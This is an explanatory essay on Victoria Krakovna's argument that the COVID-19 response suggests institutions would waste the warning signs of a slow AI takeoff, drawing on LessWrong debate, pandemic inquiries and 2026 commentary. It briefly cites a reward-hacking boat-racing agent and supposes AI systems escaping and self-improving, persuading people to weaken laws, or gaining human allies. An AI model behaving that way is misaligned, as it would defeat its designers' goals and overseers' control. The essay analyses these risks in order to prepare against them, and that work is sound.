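# The COVID-19 pandemic as an analogy for how society would respond to AI warning shots

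## Krakovna's argument from the pandemic to slow AI takeoff

People who study the risks of advanced AI have long asked how governments and the public would respond to a warning shot, a harmful or alarming event that shows a larger danger is real but falls short of irreversible catastrophe. For example, an AI system might cause an expensive accident some years before anyone builds a system capable of permanent damage. Such an event would help only if people acted on it. In 2020 there was little experience with AI to show whether they would, but COVID-19 offered indirect evidence. Experts had warned of a pandemic for years, most countries could watch the virus spread elsewhere before it reached them, and every government had to respond in public.

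Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, drew the comparison in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. She published the post in late spring 2020 on her blog and on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many AI safety researchers write, and described it as "fairly speculative".

Krakovna's argument concerns how quickly general AI arrives, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. In a fast takeoff, very powerful AI appears suddenly, with little economic or social change beforehand. In a slow takeoff, it arrives gradually. Krakovna uses a definition by Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend). Under this definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a full four years before it first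 doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy has recently grown at around 3% a year, which doubles output in more than two decades. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be an upheaval, but people would live through several years of it before the pace became faster still.

### The argument

Most people in the field treat slow takeoff as the safer prospect. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, records this as the general view and on balance shares it, with reservations. Krakovna tested the view against the pandemic. Her argument runs as follows:

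1. A slow takeoff would let society learn from experience with weaker AI, act on warning signs, and agree in good time that there is a serious problem.
2. The COVID-19 pandemic offered the same opportunities.
3. Most of the world's institutions made poor use of them.
4. Institutions no more competent than these would probably waste the opportunities again if general AI arrived gradually.
5. So unless institutions improve, nobody should count on a slow takeoff going well by default, and it may not be much safer than a fast one.

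Krakovna leaves the inference from pandemic institutions to AI institutions largely unstated, and critics of the comparison have focused on it. She concludes only that the slowness of a takeoff is a weak reason for comfort, not that a slow takeoff would end in disaster. She also allows that the upheaval of a slow takeoff might replace bad institutions with better ones, though it might equally destroy the old ones before better ones could form.

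### The early months of 2020

Her claims about the pandemic are easier to check now than when she wrote. After the World Health Assembly asked in May 2020 for an impartial review of the international response, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response published a detailed chronology in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021). The last two dates below come from the *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* (2025) of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a statutory inquiry led by the retired judge Heather Hallett.

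| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission announces 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown origin; the World Health Organization (WHO) learns of the outbreak the same day |
| 20 January 2020 | Chinese health experts confirm on television that the virus passes from person to person |
| 23 January | Wuhan goes into lockdown, with 830 known cases and 25 deaths |
| 30 January | WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
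| 11 March | WHO describes the outbreak as a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |
| 16 March | The UK government advises social distancing, self-isolation and household quarantine |
| 23 March | The UK imposes a mandatory lockdown |

WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths over the same years. The excess-death estimate also includes deaths from disrupted health care and unrecorded infections.

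### Learning from experience

Krakovna cites SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread to 29 countries and territories in 2003, as an example of wasted experience. She writes that governments learned some useful things from it but failed to generalise them to COVID-19, which people could pass on without symptoms and which she took to be more virulent. She draws a parallel with general AI, which may differ from the weaker systems before it, so that methods that kept those systems safe no longer work.

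She was right about symptoms. SARS patients did not infect others until several days after they fell ill, which the Independent Panel says made the disease easy to contain through screening and isolation, after 8,096 cases and 774 deaths. She was wrong about virulence, at least if it means how deadly a disease is to the person infected. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) gives a fatality rate of 9.6% of cases for SARS and 0.67% to 1.18% of infections for COVID-19. These are different measures, but symptomless infection was not widespread with SARS, so that probably explains little of the gap. The mistake does not weaken her argument. COVID-19 was less deadly per case but killed vastly more people because it spread so easily, and that kind of change defeats a precaution designed around the previous danger.

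British planning fits Krakovna's account less well. Hallett concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy, from 2011, dealt with influenza, and the government virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived. Yet an exercise in June 2003, after the country's first SARS case, had already drawn attention to contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and spare hospital capacity. In February 2016 health officials rehearsed a large outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, and came away with 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The Department of Health did not assign the actions, and it never produced the briefing paper. Novelty does not explain why the department failed to follow through on lessons that would have applied, and this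 failure is a more discouraging precedent for AI than the one Krakovna drew.

Other governments did learn from earlier outbreaks. After 185 MERS cases and 38 deaths in 2015, South Korea built up isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. By January 2020 it was detecting and isolating COVID-19 cases. Taiwan drew on its experience of SARS in a similar way, as Hallett also found. The Independent Panel also cites countries that had lived through Ebola, a very different disease, and used that experience to set up coordination and mobilise extra staff quickly. So lessons can carry over between dangers with different properties.

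The earlier outbreak had hurt all of these places. The UK, by contrast, had one confirmed SARS infection and no deaths, and Hallett judged that the mild influenza pandemic of 2009 gave its governments a false sense of security. This pattern is based on a handful of countries. If it held for AI, a country hit by a warning shot would learn much more from it than other countries would, and a near miss might even do harm.

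### Acting on warning signs

Krakovna describes two warnings that most governments did not act on. Experts had said for years that a coronavirus outbreak was likely, but few governments stocked up on medical supplies. Then, for at least a month while the virus spread in China, Western countries could have bought protective equipment and built up testing capacity. Pandemics are a widely recognised risk with tangible consequences, and the precautions were cheap. Since governments neglected them anyway, Krakovna sees little reason to expect a better response to general AI, whose risks are less tangible and less well understood.

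Official reviews criticize the response to long-range warnings, if anything, more harshly than Krakovna did. The Independent Panel counted at least 11 high-level panels and commissions since 2009 that made recommendations in 16 reports, and governments never implemented most of those recommendations. In 2016, one of these bodies proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparedness. The Panel expected the pandemic to cost $10 trillion in lost output by the end of 2021, enough to fund that proposal for more than 2,000 years. Nobody can say how much of the loss the extra spending would have prevented, but preventing even a small fraction would have justified it. Hallett does accept that it would have been unreasonable to expect the UK to be fully prepared for an epidemic of this size from an unknown pathogen.

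There is now near agreement that governments wasted the month of warning. The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month", and Hallett, in *Module 2 Report* (2025), used the same words about all four UK governments. According to the Panel, most countries did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and "wait and see" looked like the cheaper choice while the severity of the disease remained uncertain. For a later part of the delay, modelling cited by Hallett estimates that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July, a reduction of 48%, if the lockdown of 23 March had come a week earlier. The head of the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the Inquiry in February 2026 about how it had presented its modelling, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page.

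Krakovna's point about supplies needs some adjustment. In early February 2020, WHO's Director-General was already warning of delays of four to six months for face masks and protective suits. A country that moved fast could still have bought some, but not every country could have done so at once, and the time to buy cheaply had passed. Governments also had some stockpiles. The UK held a pandemic stock of protective equipment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026) describes as inadequate to meet demand and poorly managed. Officials then bought in a hurry, and almost £10 billion of the roughly £15 billion spent on protective equipment went to waste.

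Another difficulty with Krakovna's proviso that institutions might improve is that experts before 2020 could not tell which institutions were good. The United States had the highest overall score on the Global Health Security Index, an academic ranking of countries' readiness, but the Independent Panel found that neither this index nor the official assessments predicted how countries would perform. In Britain, the deputy chief medical officer for England told an early press conference that the country was an "international exemplar" of preparedness, as BBC News recalled in *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. A government could be just as sincerely mistaken about its readiness for an AI accident.

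### Reaching agreement in time

Krakovna observes that, despite many warnings and several earlier epidemics, people took a long time to agree that COVID-19 was serious, and that as late as March 2020 many still dismissed it as "overblown" or "just like the flu". Anyone who wanted a timely response had to act before there was a consensus and risk looking foolish. She sees the same irony in arguments about AI, where people who dismiss the risk seem like prudent sceptics and those who want early action seem to be panicking. People may also keep redefining "real" AI to exclude each new advance.

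She therefore expects general AI to arrive without a fire alarm, even in a slow takeoff. A fire alarm here is a signal that makes it socially acceptable to act on a danger because everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. Smoke under a door is not a fire alarm in this sense, because each person in the room can see it and still wait for somebody else to get up.

The pandemic is an odd test of the idea, because international law did contain an alarm. WHO's declaration of 30 January was the loudest alarm it could raise, and most countries did not respond forcefully. WHO first called the outbreak a "pandemic", a word the International Health Regulations did not then use or define, on 11 March, and a large number of countries began concerted action only that month. The Independent Panel does not separate the effect of the word from the effect of widespread infection at home or hospitals filling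 with patients, which many governments also faced by then. Either way, an official declaration was not enough to create common knowledge of the danger, which gives some support to Krakovna's expectation about AI.

But the sceptics in February had some reason for doubt. An early outbreak may come to nothing, and Hallett notes that closer surveillance brings more false alarms, each of which reduces public trust. Officials who hesitate to sound an alarm about AI will be able to give the same reason.

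### Krakovna's later review

Krakovna revisited the post for LessWrong's 2020 Review, in which forum members reassess and vote on posts from that year. Writing after the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021, she still generally endorsed her claims and the overall analogy, and she added examples.

Several of these concerned failures to learn within the same pandemic. The UK delayed locking down against the more transmissible Alpha variant because ministers did not want to "cancel Christmas", although they already knew that early lockdowns work much better than late ones. Canada, the UK and others responded to Omicron with travel bans when it was already spreading inside their borders. On consensus, she pointed out that people were slow to accept masks and airborne transmission, and that many buildings continued to scrub surfaces. She also saw the virus's possible laboratory origin as an unheeded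 warning about gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities.

Krakovna believed, however, that governments had generally moved faster against Omicron than against the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions get better at reacting to warning signs with practice. Accidents with narrow AI (systems built for limited tasks) might then prepare institutions for more serious accidents. She had this hope only for warning signs similar to those institutions had faced before.

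The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's findings support Krakovna's point about Alpha. It judged the emergence of such a variant "entirely foreseeable", yet all four governments kept their plans to relax the rules for Christmas until infections became critical. The findings on Omicron weaken her more hopeful example. The UK still recorded over 30,000 deaths of people with COVID-19 from November 2021 to June 2022, and the Inquiry concluded that the consequences would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants. Advisers had repeatedly named a variant able to overcome immunity as the biggest strategic risk, but the Inquiry found no detailed contingency plans for one.

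The Delta variant, which she did not mention, supports her hope better. When it emerged in March 2021, all four governments postponed the easing of restrictions so that more people could be vaccinated, and the Inquiry credits them with learning from the earlier lockdowns. They faced much the same decision they had got wrong twice in the previous year, which is the kind of repetition her proviso requires.

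## Whether the pandemic resembles a gradual arrival of advanced AI

Krakovna's comparison works only if the pandemic gave institutions the kind of chance that a slow takeoff would give them. Several commenters on her post disputed that it did. Most shared her worry about AI and argued mainly about which parts of the pandemic were relevant to it.

### A sudden virus and a gradual technology

Matthew Barnett, a regular writer on the forum, thought the pandemic looked more like a fast takeoff because the virus appeared suddenly at the start of 2020. In a slow takeoff, AI systems all over the world would gain abilities gradually.

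Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, replied that the danger was already known even though the virus was new. Swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had caused alarm in the previous two decades, and Bill Gates had been warning of a pandemic, yet most Western countries did not take basic precautions. Pace thought the comparison with a fast takeoff would fit best in a world that had never seen this sort of epidemic.

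Krakovna partly agreed with both of them. She had started her draft with a "medium" takeoff in mind, one that lasts months. She considered the response in 2020, once the threat was apparent, most relevant to a takeoff of that length, and the general state of readiness before 2020 most relevant to a slow takeoff. She also accepted that epidemics do not grow steadily more severe, whereas AI systems in a slow takeoff probably would grow steadily more capable, and she saw this difference as a reason for optimism.

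The decade of unimplemented recommendations before the pandemic is better evidence about a slow takeoff than the lost month of February 2020, though that month is the most vivid failure. The actions from the UK's MERS exercise that the health department never assigned are also better evidence. However, accidents can be sudden even when capabilities grow slowly. If an AI system did serious damage in the third year of a slow takeoff, officials might have only weeks to respond, and February 2020 would be a fair guide to how they would respond.

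### Whether people would notice

Barnett also expected the effects of AI to be as obvious as those of cars, because AI would be doing a lot of important work in the economy before the most dramatic changes came. The effects of COVID-19 were less obvious. It took months of data analysis to establish that the disease was worse than seasonal flu, most people did not see it affecting everyone around them, and it mainly killed old people, whose deaths Barnett thought the public takes less seriously than it admits.

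Krakovna agreed that people would see the economic effects, but she doubted they would conclude that much more powerful systems would soon follow. She thought that if every home had a general-purpose robot, some people would worry more about general AI, while others would point out that their own robot was not trying to take over the world. She expected the share of people who take the risk seriously to rise steadily, with no broad consensus until late.

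Her doubt comes from people's difficulty grasping exponential growth. If infections double every three days, for example, an outbreak of 100 cases reaches only 3,200 after 15 days but more than 100,000 after 30. Anyone who judges the danger by the current number of cases will think it is small for most of the time when preparing would help.

Writers on AI have since used early 2020 to make this point about AI progress. In September 2025, according to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on the game-playing system AlphaGo, compared talk of an AI "bubble" with early reactions to the virus, when the trend already made the scale of the pandemic obvious but most politicians and journalists had not caught up. *Something big is happening in AI*, by the software entrepreneur Matt Shumer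 (2026), brought the comparison to a much larger audience that February. Shumer told readers that they were in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. His evidence came mostly from his own work, in which he would describe an app to an AI system, leave for four hours and come back to a finished product.

Both comparisons concern noticing AI progress, which is different from responding to a warning shot. A government can follow AI progress closely and still do nothing after an accident, which may provoke a fierce reaction even from a public that had ignored the trend. Shumer advised individuals to pay for the best models, practise for an hour a day and build up savings. He was writing about jobs, so his essay has little bearing on whether a regulator would act after an AI system caused harm.

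In *AI Is Not Covid*, John Coogan replied to Shumer that infections followed a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off as the virus runs out of people to infect. He expected people to experience AI as a series of such curves, with bottlenecks that leave time to adjust. But knowing that the curve was logistic would not have reassured anyone in early 2020. In the standard logistic model, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. When WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, the 118,000 reported cases were about 0.0015% of the 8 billion people who could catch the virus, so on this model growth was still almost perfectly exponential. AI progress may level off too, but that is reassuring only if it happens before the systems become dangerous.

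Pedro Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, argued that COVID-19 was "indifferent to human institutions", whereas AI reaches people through markets, regulation, procurement and liability rules. This is a good reason to expect offices to change more slowly than Shumer predicted, but a weaker reply to Krakovna. Institutions had some effect on the spread of the virus, since South Korea and Taiwan contained it early and others did not, and her argument is about that difference. Procurement rules also don't slow a dangerous system that is still inside the company that built it.

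The exchange supports Krakovna over Barnett on the narrower question of visibility. Coogan disliked the COVID-19 comparison but agreed with Shumer that many people outside the industry still judged AI by older, much weaker models. This is weak evidence, because both men work in or around technology companies and were describing their acquaintances, but it fits Krakovna's expectation that people can use a technology without seeing where it is heading.

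### Novelty, time and prevention

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, accepted that the response to COVID-19 had been worse than it could have been, but thought a slow takeoff differed from the pandemic in three ways. In his view, COVID-19 brought many novel problems, people would have more time to make decisions about AI, and they could prevent alignment problems from arising at all. He made these points briefly in June 2020 in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly research digest he edited, and at more length under Krakovna's post.

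Shah's main example of novelty was the supply of masks. In an earlier epidemic, he supposed, a country that ran short could have bought masks from a country without the disease, but in 2020 everyone was short at once. Most of the United States had also never been through a long stay-at-home order, and officials had to work out what it should cover. He expected AI to be different because the underlying causes of misalignment would stay much the same as systems became more powerful, even though its effects would grow far worse. Researchers could therefore find and fix those causes in weaker systems.

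Pace was astonished that anyone would expect fewer surprises from an unprecedented technology than from a disease. Shah then narrowed his claim. He said powerful AI would bring more new problems than COVID-19 had when judged from 2020, but fewer when judged from perhaps two years before the point of no return, at least for the causes of misalignment.

Raemon, another member of the LessWrong team, went after the other half of the argument. The failures he had in mind were simple and well understood:

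- The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hampered efforts to expand testing.
- Hospitals did not start reusing protective equipment, although they would clearly have to within a month.
- Governments waited three weeks to lock down when simple arithmetic called for speed.
- Health agencies made misleading statements.

Shah conceded the point and added a note to his comment that the world had failed even on known problems, so novelty does not explain the failure. Krakovna similarly objected that anyone who expected a global respiratory pandemic could have foreseen the shortage of protective equipment. The UK health department's neglect of its own MERS exercise also supports Raemon's view.

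Shah's claim about the causes of misalignment does not depend on the pandemic. The exchange did not refute it, but another commenter doubted that weak systems would reveal every problem in advance. For example, an AI system might learn to value humans and then discover that the world is made of atoms, and it is unclear what the system would then value. The commenter thought that people who can solve problems only after encountering them should expect disaster.

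Shah replied that this depends on what counts as encountering a problem. For example, an AI system trained to score points in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect turbo boosts instead of finishing the race. The lesson could be only that this training method fails on this level of this game, which would not help with anything else, or it could be that AI systems sometimes do not benefit people, in which case developers have already encountered the whole problem. Shah did not know how to decide which lesson was right. The same uncertainty applies to Krakovna's example of SARS, from which Taiwan drew broader lessons than the UK did.

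Shah pointed out that most institutions acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for the virus but would be fast enough in a slow takeoff, where he expected institutions to have several years to make the relevant decisions. But he thought AI might never produce a definite crisis that makes institutions hurry, and that warning signs might lead them to act on something other than the risk of extinction.

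A slow takeoff would give governments more time to prepare but less pressure to do so, and the lack of pressure probably matters more. Governments had years to prepare for a pandemic before 2020, but no crisis forced them to, and most did little. In Krakovna's division of the evidence, those years are the part of the pandemic record closest to a slow takeoff.

Shah's point about prevention holds up better. Alignment research aims to stop anyone from deploying a dangerous system, whereas governments in 2020 were trying to limit the damage from a virus that was already spreading. Krakovna answered that people can prevent pandemics too, by reducing contact with wild animals and tightening laboratory safety. Shah agreed that such measures make pandemics less likely, though they cannot rule them out. He thought the right comparison was with efforts to prevent pandemics before COVID-19, and he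 was unsure whether those had been especially inadequate. A pandemic can also begin without anyone deciding to start one, while an advanced AI system exists only because a developer chose to build it. Others can try to influence that choice, but the response to COVID-19 is poor evidence about how well they would do so.

Shah relied on this possibility when discussing extinction. He was willing to defend the claim that, in a slow takeoff, institutions work well enough to keep the probability of extinction below 80%, and probably below 50%, because people could coordinate not to build powerful AI if alignment turned out to be impossible. These figures are upper limits based on a single consideration rather than his best estimate.

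Raemon's picture of the last years before general AI makes that coordination look harder. He imagined several companies with similar technology, some as careful as New Zealand and Singapore had been with the virus, and others without the political will to slow down. In the pandemic, a careful country could protect most of its own people for a time even if its neighbours were careless, but a careful AI company could not protect anyone from a system its competitor released. Another commenter thought a slow takeoff might be worse than a fast one for a related reason. Aligned systems would have less of a head start, and the extra work of keeping them aligned would hold them back, so institutions would have to keep unaligned competitors shut down until the aligned systems gained an edge.

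Raemon and Shah also disagreed about regulators. Raemon expected any agency to do what its incentives reward, including justifying its own existence, and he interpreted the FDA's conduct that way. Shah was reluctant to believe that a small group of people working full time on a problem would pursue their own goals so irrationally. He thought institutions might well adopt terrible AI policies, then notice the mistakes and fix them. A slow takeoff would leave time to do so, provided the early mistakes were not permanent.

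### Political allies for a dangerous system

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, was more pessimistic than Krakovna and did not make his pessimism conditional, as she had, on institutions failing to improve. He expected AI risk to become a partisan issue, and he thought a dangerous AI system would easily find human "allies" to help block an effective response. He therefore thought better institutions would require far-reaching reform of democratic politics. Many people already work on political dysfunction, he argued, so somebody would have found and applied any easy remedies. Krakovna agreed that reform is very hard but suggested, without much confidence, that powerful AI short of full generality might help.

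AI looks worse than the pandemic in one respect, because an AI system can have customers, investors and grateful users who might defend it without any sinister motive. People disagreed bitterly about lockdowns, but hardly anyone wanted the virus itself to spread for their own benefit.

*Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing ...* (Chilson and Frazier, 2026), a reply to Shumer, shows how the argument might go. Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, both of the Abundance Institute, complained that opening an essay on AI with a deadly pandemic was bound to frighten people, and that legislators already felt pressure to clamp down because so many people fear AI. They praised a Montana law that limits government restrictions on the use of AI, and described a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness and get him the care he needed. Their article does not confirm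 Dai's prediction, because Shumer had not proposed any restrictions and they were not defending a system that anyone had shown to be dangerous. But they also wrote that the protective behaviour of 2020 was not "properly calibrated" even for a pandemic. People who remember 2020 as an overreaction will draw the opposite lesson to Krakovna's, and appealing to the pandemic again is unlikely to persuade them.

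### How far one case can move an estimate

Dai asked Krakovna how much COVID-19 had changed her overall assessment of AI risk. She said it had changed only slightly, because the response had only mildly surprised her given what she already thought of institutions. Dai had already been pessimistic, and he mainly learned more from the pandemic about the details of how coordination fails.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a failure on this scale might move a careful person only so far. Suppose that institutions competent to handle a slow takeoff would still fail a test like COVID-19 40% of the time, and that incompetent ones would fail it 90% of the time. Someone who starts with a 50% belief that institutions are competent then sees them fail. By Bayes' theorem, the new belief is

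(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.20 / 0.65 ≈ 31%.

The result depends on the starting belief and on how well the test separates competent institutions from incompetent ones. The differences Shah describes matter because the less a pandemic resembles a slow takeoff, the closer together the two failure rates should be. The last column of the table uses rates of 60% and 80% to represent a looser resemblance.

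| Belief in competence before the pandemic | After a failure, with rates of 40% and 90% | After a failure, with rates of 60% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 87% |
| 50% | 31% | 43% |
| 10% | 5% | 8% |

People who already expected little from institutions, like Dai, can't lower their expectations much further. Optimists also keep most of their confidence after one failure. In the table, someone who was undecided changes their view the most.

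The commenters' estimates of the danger from AI were much further apart than this. Dai thought most prominent researchers put the risk between 1% and 10%, and asked whether recent events had changed that. Another commenter disputed that this had ever been the consensus, and a third put the chance of unaligned AI ending civilisation at around 75%. Going from 10% to 75% multiplies the odds by 27. In the illustration, the pandemic multiplies the odds that institutions are incompetent by 2.25, and the odds of catastrophe would rise by less than that if anything besides institutions affects the outcome.

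## Strong reactions once the danger was visible

Krakovna's evidence came mostly from what governments failed to do before March 2020. In *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a LessWrong post from June 2020, Sammy Martin drew a more hopeful lesson from what happened next. (X-risks, or existential risks, threaten humanity's survival or long-term future.) Martin agreed that planning had been as poor as pessimists expected, but argued that many of them, himself included, had underestimated how forcefully governments and ordinary people would react once they could see the danger.

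Martin called this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, after a Latin joke in a Discworld novel that means "we who are about to die don't want to". It is a forceful response that comes only once danger is visible and near. He thought it worked only as a brake and would not last once the threat receded.

### Forecasts that were too gloomy

Martin collected forecasts from early in the pandemic that looked too gloomy by June. On 19 March, the economist Robin Hanson told readers not to have high hopes if their government copied only a few surface features of China's policy. Two months later, countries from Germany to New Zealand had copied some features, left out the harshest, and suppressed their first outbreaks. Behavioural scientists advising the British government had been almost certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown well enough, but compliance was higher than they expected.

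Wei Dai made the most extreme forecast, predicting on 1 March that half the world would catch the virus and that 190 to 760 million people would die. By June, forecasters at Good Judgment, a company that pools predictions, put the chance of more than 80 million deaths at 1%.

Dai's forecast is weaker evidence for Martin than it looks. Dai's range implies that 5% to 20% of the 3.8 billion people infected (half of the world's 7.6 billion) would die. Martin acknowledged that early data overstated the disease's severity, and that around 2% of those infected would die even if hospitals could not cope. At 2%, the same number of infections would kill 76 million people. Much of Dai's error therefore came from overestimating how deadly the virus was. The reaction can explain only part of the remaining gap between 76 million and WHO's estimate of 22.1 million excess deaths, because vaccines also saved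 many lives.

The forecasts about behaviour don't have this problem, since a milder virus should have made people less willing to stay at home. Martin chose his examples after the event, mostly from people he read, so they show that the mistake was common in his circle and among some government advisers, but not how common it was among forecasters generally. One commenter had independently described the same mistake as "sleepwalk bias", the assumption that people will sleepwalk into disaster more than is plausible.

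### Why the reproduction number hovered near 1

Martin estimated that, before anyone reacted, each infected person would infect three to four others. Yet in the United States, which had little coordinated policy, this number, called R, stayed close to 1 for months. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had found this odd. Nothing in the biology of the virus would keep R at exactly 1, the point at which an epidemic neither grows nor shrinks.

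Martin's explanation was a control system, which works like a thermostat. When cases rise, people get scared and stay home, officials tighten the rules, and R falls below 1. Cases then drop, people relax and go out, and R climbs back above 1. R can hover around 1 without anyone aiming for it, because people respond to whether things are getting better or worse. In a later update under the post, Martin reported that the American figure had reached 1 for the third time and was falling again, which suggested one full cycle.

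Government planning could push R lower than this. European lockdowns brought it to between 0.6 and 0.8, and it reached 0.4 in Wuhan. Some of the drop was voluntary, as people in many countries had stopped going out before their governments told them to. Martin concluded that planning adds to a reaction that happens anyway, so even modest foresight could determine whether an epidemic grew or shrank.

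However, an R of 1 only keeps the number of new infections steady, and if that number is high, people keep dying at a steady rate. The system also depends on conditions that Martin thought were historically unusual. The danger has to unfold over months, so that people have time to alternate between caution and carelessness, and they need almost immediate information about how bad things are.

### When a late reaction is enough

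Martin pointed out that the same response would have worked perfectly against a virus with an R0 of 1.5 to 2, and would clearly have failed against one with an R0 of 8. To show why, the table below applies an 80% cut in transmission to four imaginary viruses, the same cut that lowers R from 3 to 0.6 or from 4 to 0.8. A generation is the time it takes one set of infected people to infect the next.

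| R0 | R after an 80% cut | Cut needed to bring R to 1 | Growth in new infections over five generations without a reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 33% | 8-fold |
| 2 | 0.4 | 50% | 32-fold |
| 3.5 | 0.7 | 71% | 525-fold |
| 8 | 1.6 | 88% | 33,000-fold |

At an R0 of 3.5, the lockdown ends the outbreak. If 100 people are newly infected when it begins, about 17 are newly infected five generations later. At an R0 of 8, the same lockdown leaves about 1,050 people newly infected after five generations, and the number is still growing. Only measures like Wuhan's, which cut transmission by nearly 90%, might have contained such a virus. The delay before anyone reacts also does far more harm (see the last column).

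The strong reaction in 2020 does not show whether a similar reaction would be enough for AI. That depends on how fast the danger from AI grows and how much of it the available measures can remove, both of which are unknown.

### A late reaction to AI

Martin imagined a slow takeoff that lasts a couple of years. Some warning sign gets slightly worse every day. Some safety researchers raise the alarm, but most people ignore them. Smaller disasters happen, as SARS and MERS did before COVID-19, and nobody learns much from them. Governments and major news organisations announce there is nothing to worry about. Then attitudes change suddenly for no obvious reason, and governments ban or restrict AI development just before the crisis, or possibly when it is already too late.

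Martin based the sudden change, the least obvious part of the scenario, on February and March 2020, when even experts who were raising the alarm softened their warnings to avoid causing panic. Krakovna described this situation as having no fire alarm. Once enough people speak openly, opinion can flip without any new information. Martin inferred that a short warning could be much more useful than the record of wasted warnings would lead one to expect, provided it was long enough for opinion to flip. A commenter asked how slow a takeoff would have to be for that, but nobody in the discussion had a figure.

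The control system looks less likely to apply to AI than the sudden change in opinion. In the pandemic, people relaxed when cases fell, and fewer cases meant less immediate danger. But AI accidents could become rarer for a year while the systems grew more capable. People who relaxed during that year would face a greater danger the next time they became frightened.

Another commenter worried that the reaction had worked in 2020 only because isolating was also in people's own interest. People who stayed at home protected themselves immediately, whether or not anyone else did, but a careful AI company would still be exposed to its competitors' systems. This is a serious objection to relying on companies to restrain themselves, but less so to relying on governments, which can bind all the companies in their country at once, though not those abroad.

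Martin wondered whether people would react as strongly to AI. Diseases have killed people throughout history, and contagion provokes an instinctive disgust that a misaligned AI system might not. But Chilson and Frazier complain about public fear of AI, which suggests that this fear may be more common than Martin expected. However, people who fear for their jobs will not necessarily support measures to prevent a catastrophe.

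A later comment raised a more technical problem. The simplest late ban would limit the computing power used to train AI systems. If the ban came when superintelligent AI would take only 10 or 100 times more computing power, better algorithms could make up the difference. If, for example, algorithms improved enough each year to do the same work with a third of the computing power, they would cover a factor of 10 in about two years and a factor of 100 in about four. The commenter expected such policies to last several years at most, and thought that highly persuasive AI systems would also weaken the laws.

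A ban that also covered algorithmic research might last longer, but it would be harder to enforce. In the pandemic, the time gained from lockdowns was valuable because scientists used it to develop vaccines. A pause in AI development would similarly be most useful if researchers had a plan for using it.

### Policies in the drawer

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, switched from AI to the COVID-19 response for a full year and described the experience in *Learning from crisis*, a series of posts he wrote with Gavin Leech. In one of them, *Hinges and crises* (2022), he set out four conditions under which lessons from the pandemic could transfer to another risk:

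- The crisis unfolds over weeks or years, not seconds or hours.
- Governments have some role in it.
- People can see at least part of the danger.
- The general population is involved in some way.

A gradual takeoff in which governments struggle to understand events but can still regulate would meet these conditions, while an AI system that escapes and improves itself within hours would not. The conditions don't cover Martin's question of whether the available measures are strong enough, so a crisis could meet all four and still end badly.

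Kulveit was most interested in how quickly the range of acceptable policies widened. Western countries closed their borders completely, ordered people to stay at home for long periods, and sent unconditional payments to large parts of the population. He noted that governments missed many other opportunities. He argued that which ones they take may depend on whether somebody already has a suitable proposal "in the drawer", a team of experts ready to advise, and the right contacts. He proposed an emergency response team, because writing books and funding basic research are too slow when events unfold over weeks.

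Preparation of this kind partly addresses the worry about late bans. Frightened politicians choose from the available proposals, and one written in advance can cover algorithms as well as computing power. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a more recent post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that almost no one is doing this work, especially for ambiguous incidents.

### Differences between governments

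Governments also varied widely around the average. In a 2022 exchange among people who study AI risk, one participant with first-hand experience of government decisions contrasted the "highly incompetent" early response of the United States with the "quite competent" one in Taiwan. He also thought that Australia, Czechia, Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland had done mostly sensible things early on. He put the gap between a median early response and a good one at one to two standard deviations. If response quality were normally distributed, about one government in six would do at least one standard deviation better than the median and about one in 44 at least two, so a good response would be uncommon but well within human ability.

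Another participant doubted that this offered much hope for AI. If Taiwan did well because of its experience with SARS, no government will have equivalent experience with general AI. COVID-19 was also easier to deal with, because people could understand how it spread, masks and closed borders were effective and comparatively cheap, and the virus could not plan against people.

The reply was that SARS was only one of several causes, along with the state's ability to carry out many measures quickly and whether someone who understood the problem well was advising the politicians when they panicked. The examples of Czechia and Iceland support this, since neither had a SARS outbreak. But the claim covered only the first months, and its author accepted that almost every government made mistakes later. Others in the exchange disputed even the choice of Australia, because they thought its long restrictions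 had done more harm than good.

He also observed that the typical government responds to a new crisis by copying other governments. This makes the first few responses unusually important, since a poor policy could spread as easily as a good one. Copying would also work less well for AI if most of the leading developers were in one or two countries, because other governments might have no one to apply the copied rules to.

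### The AI incidents of 2026

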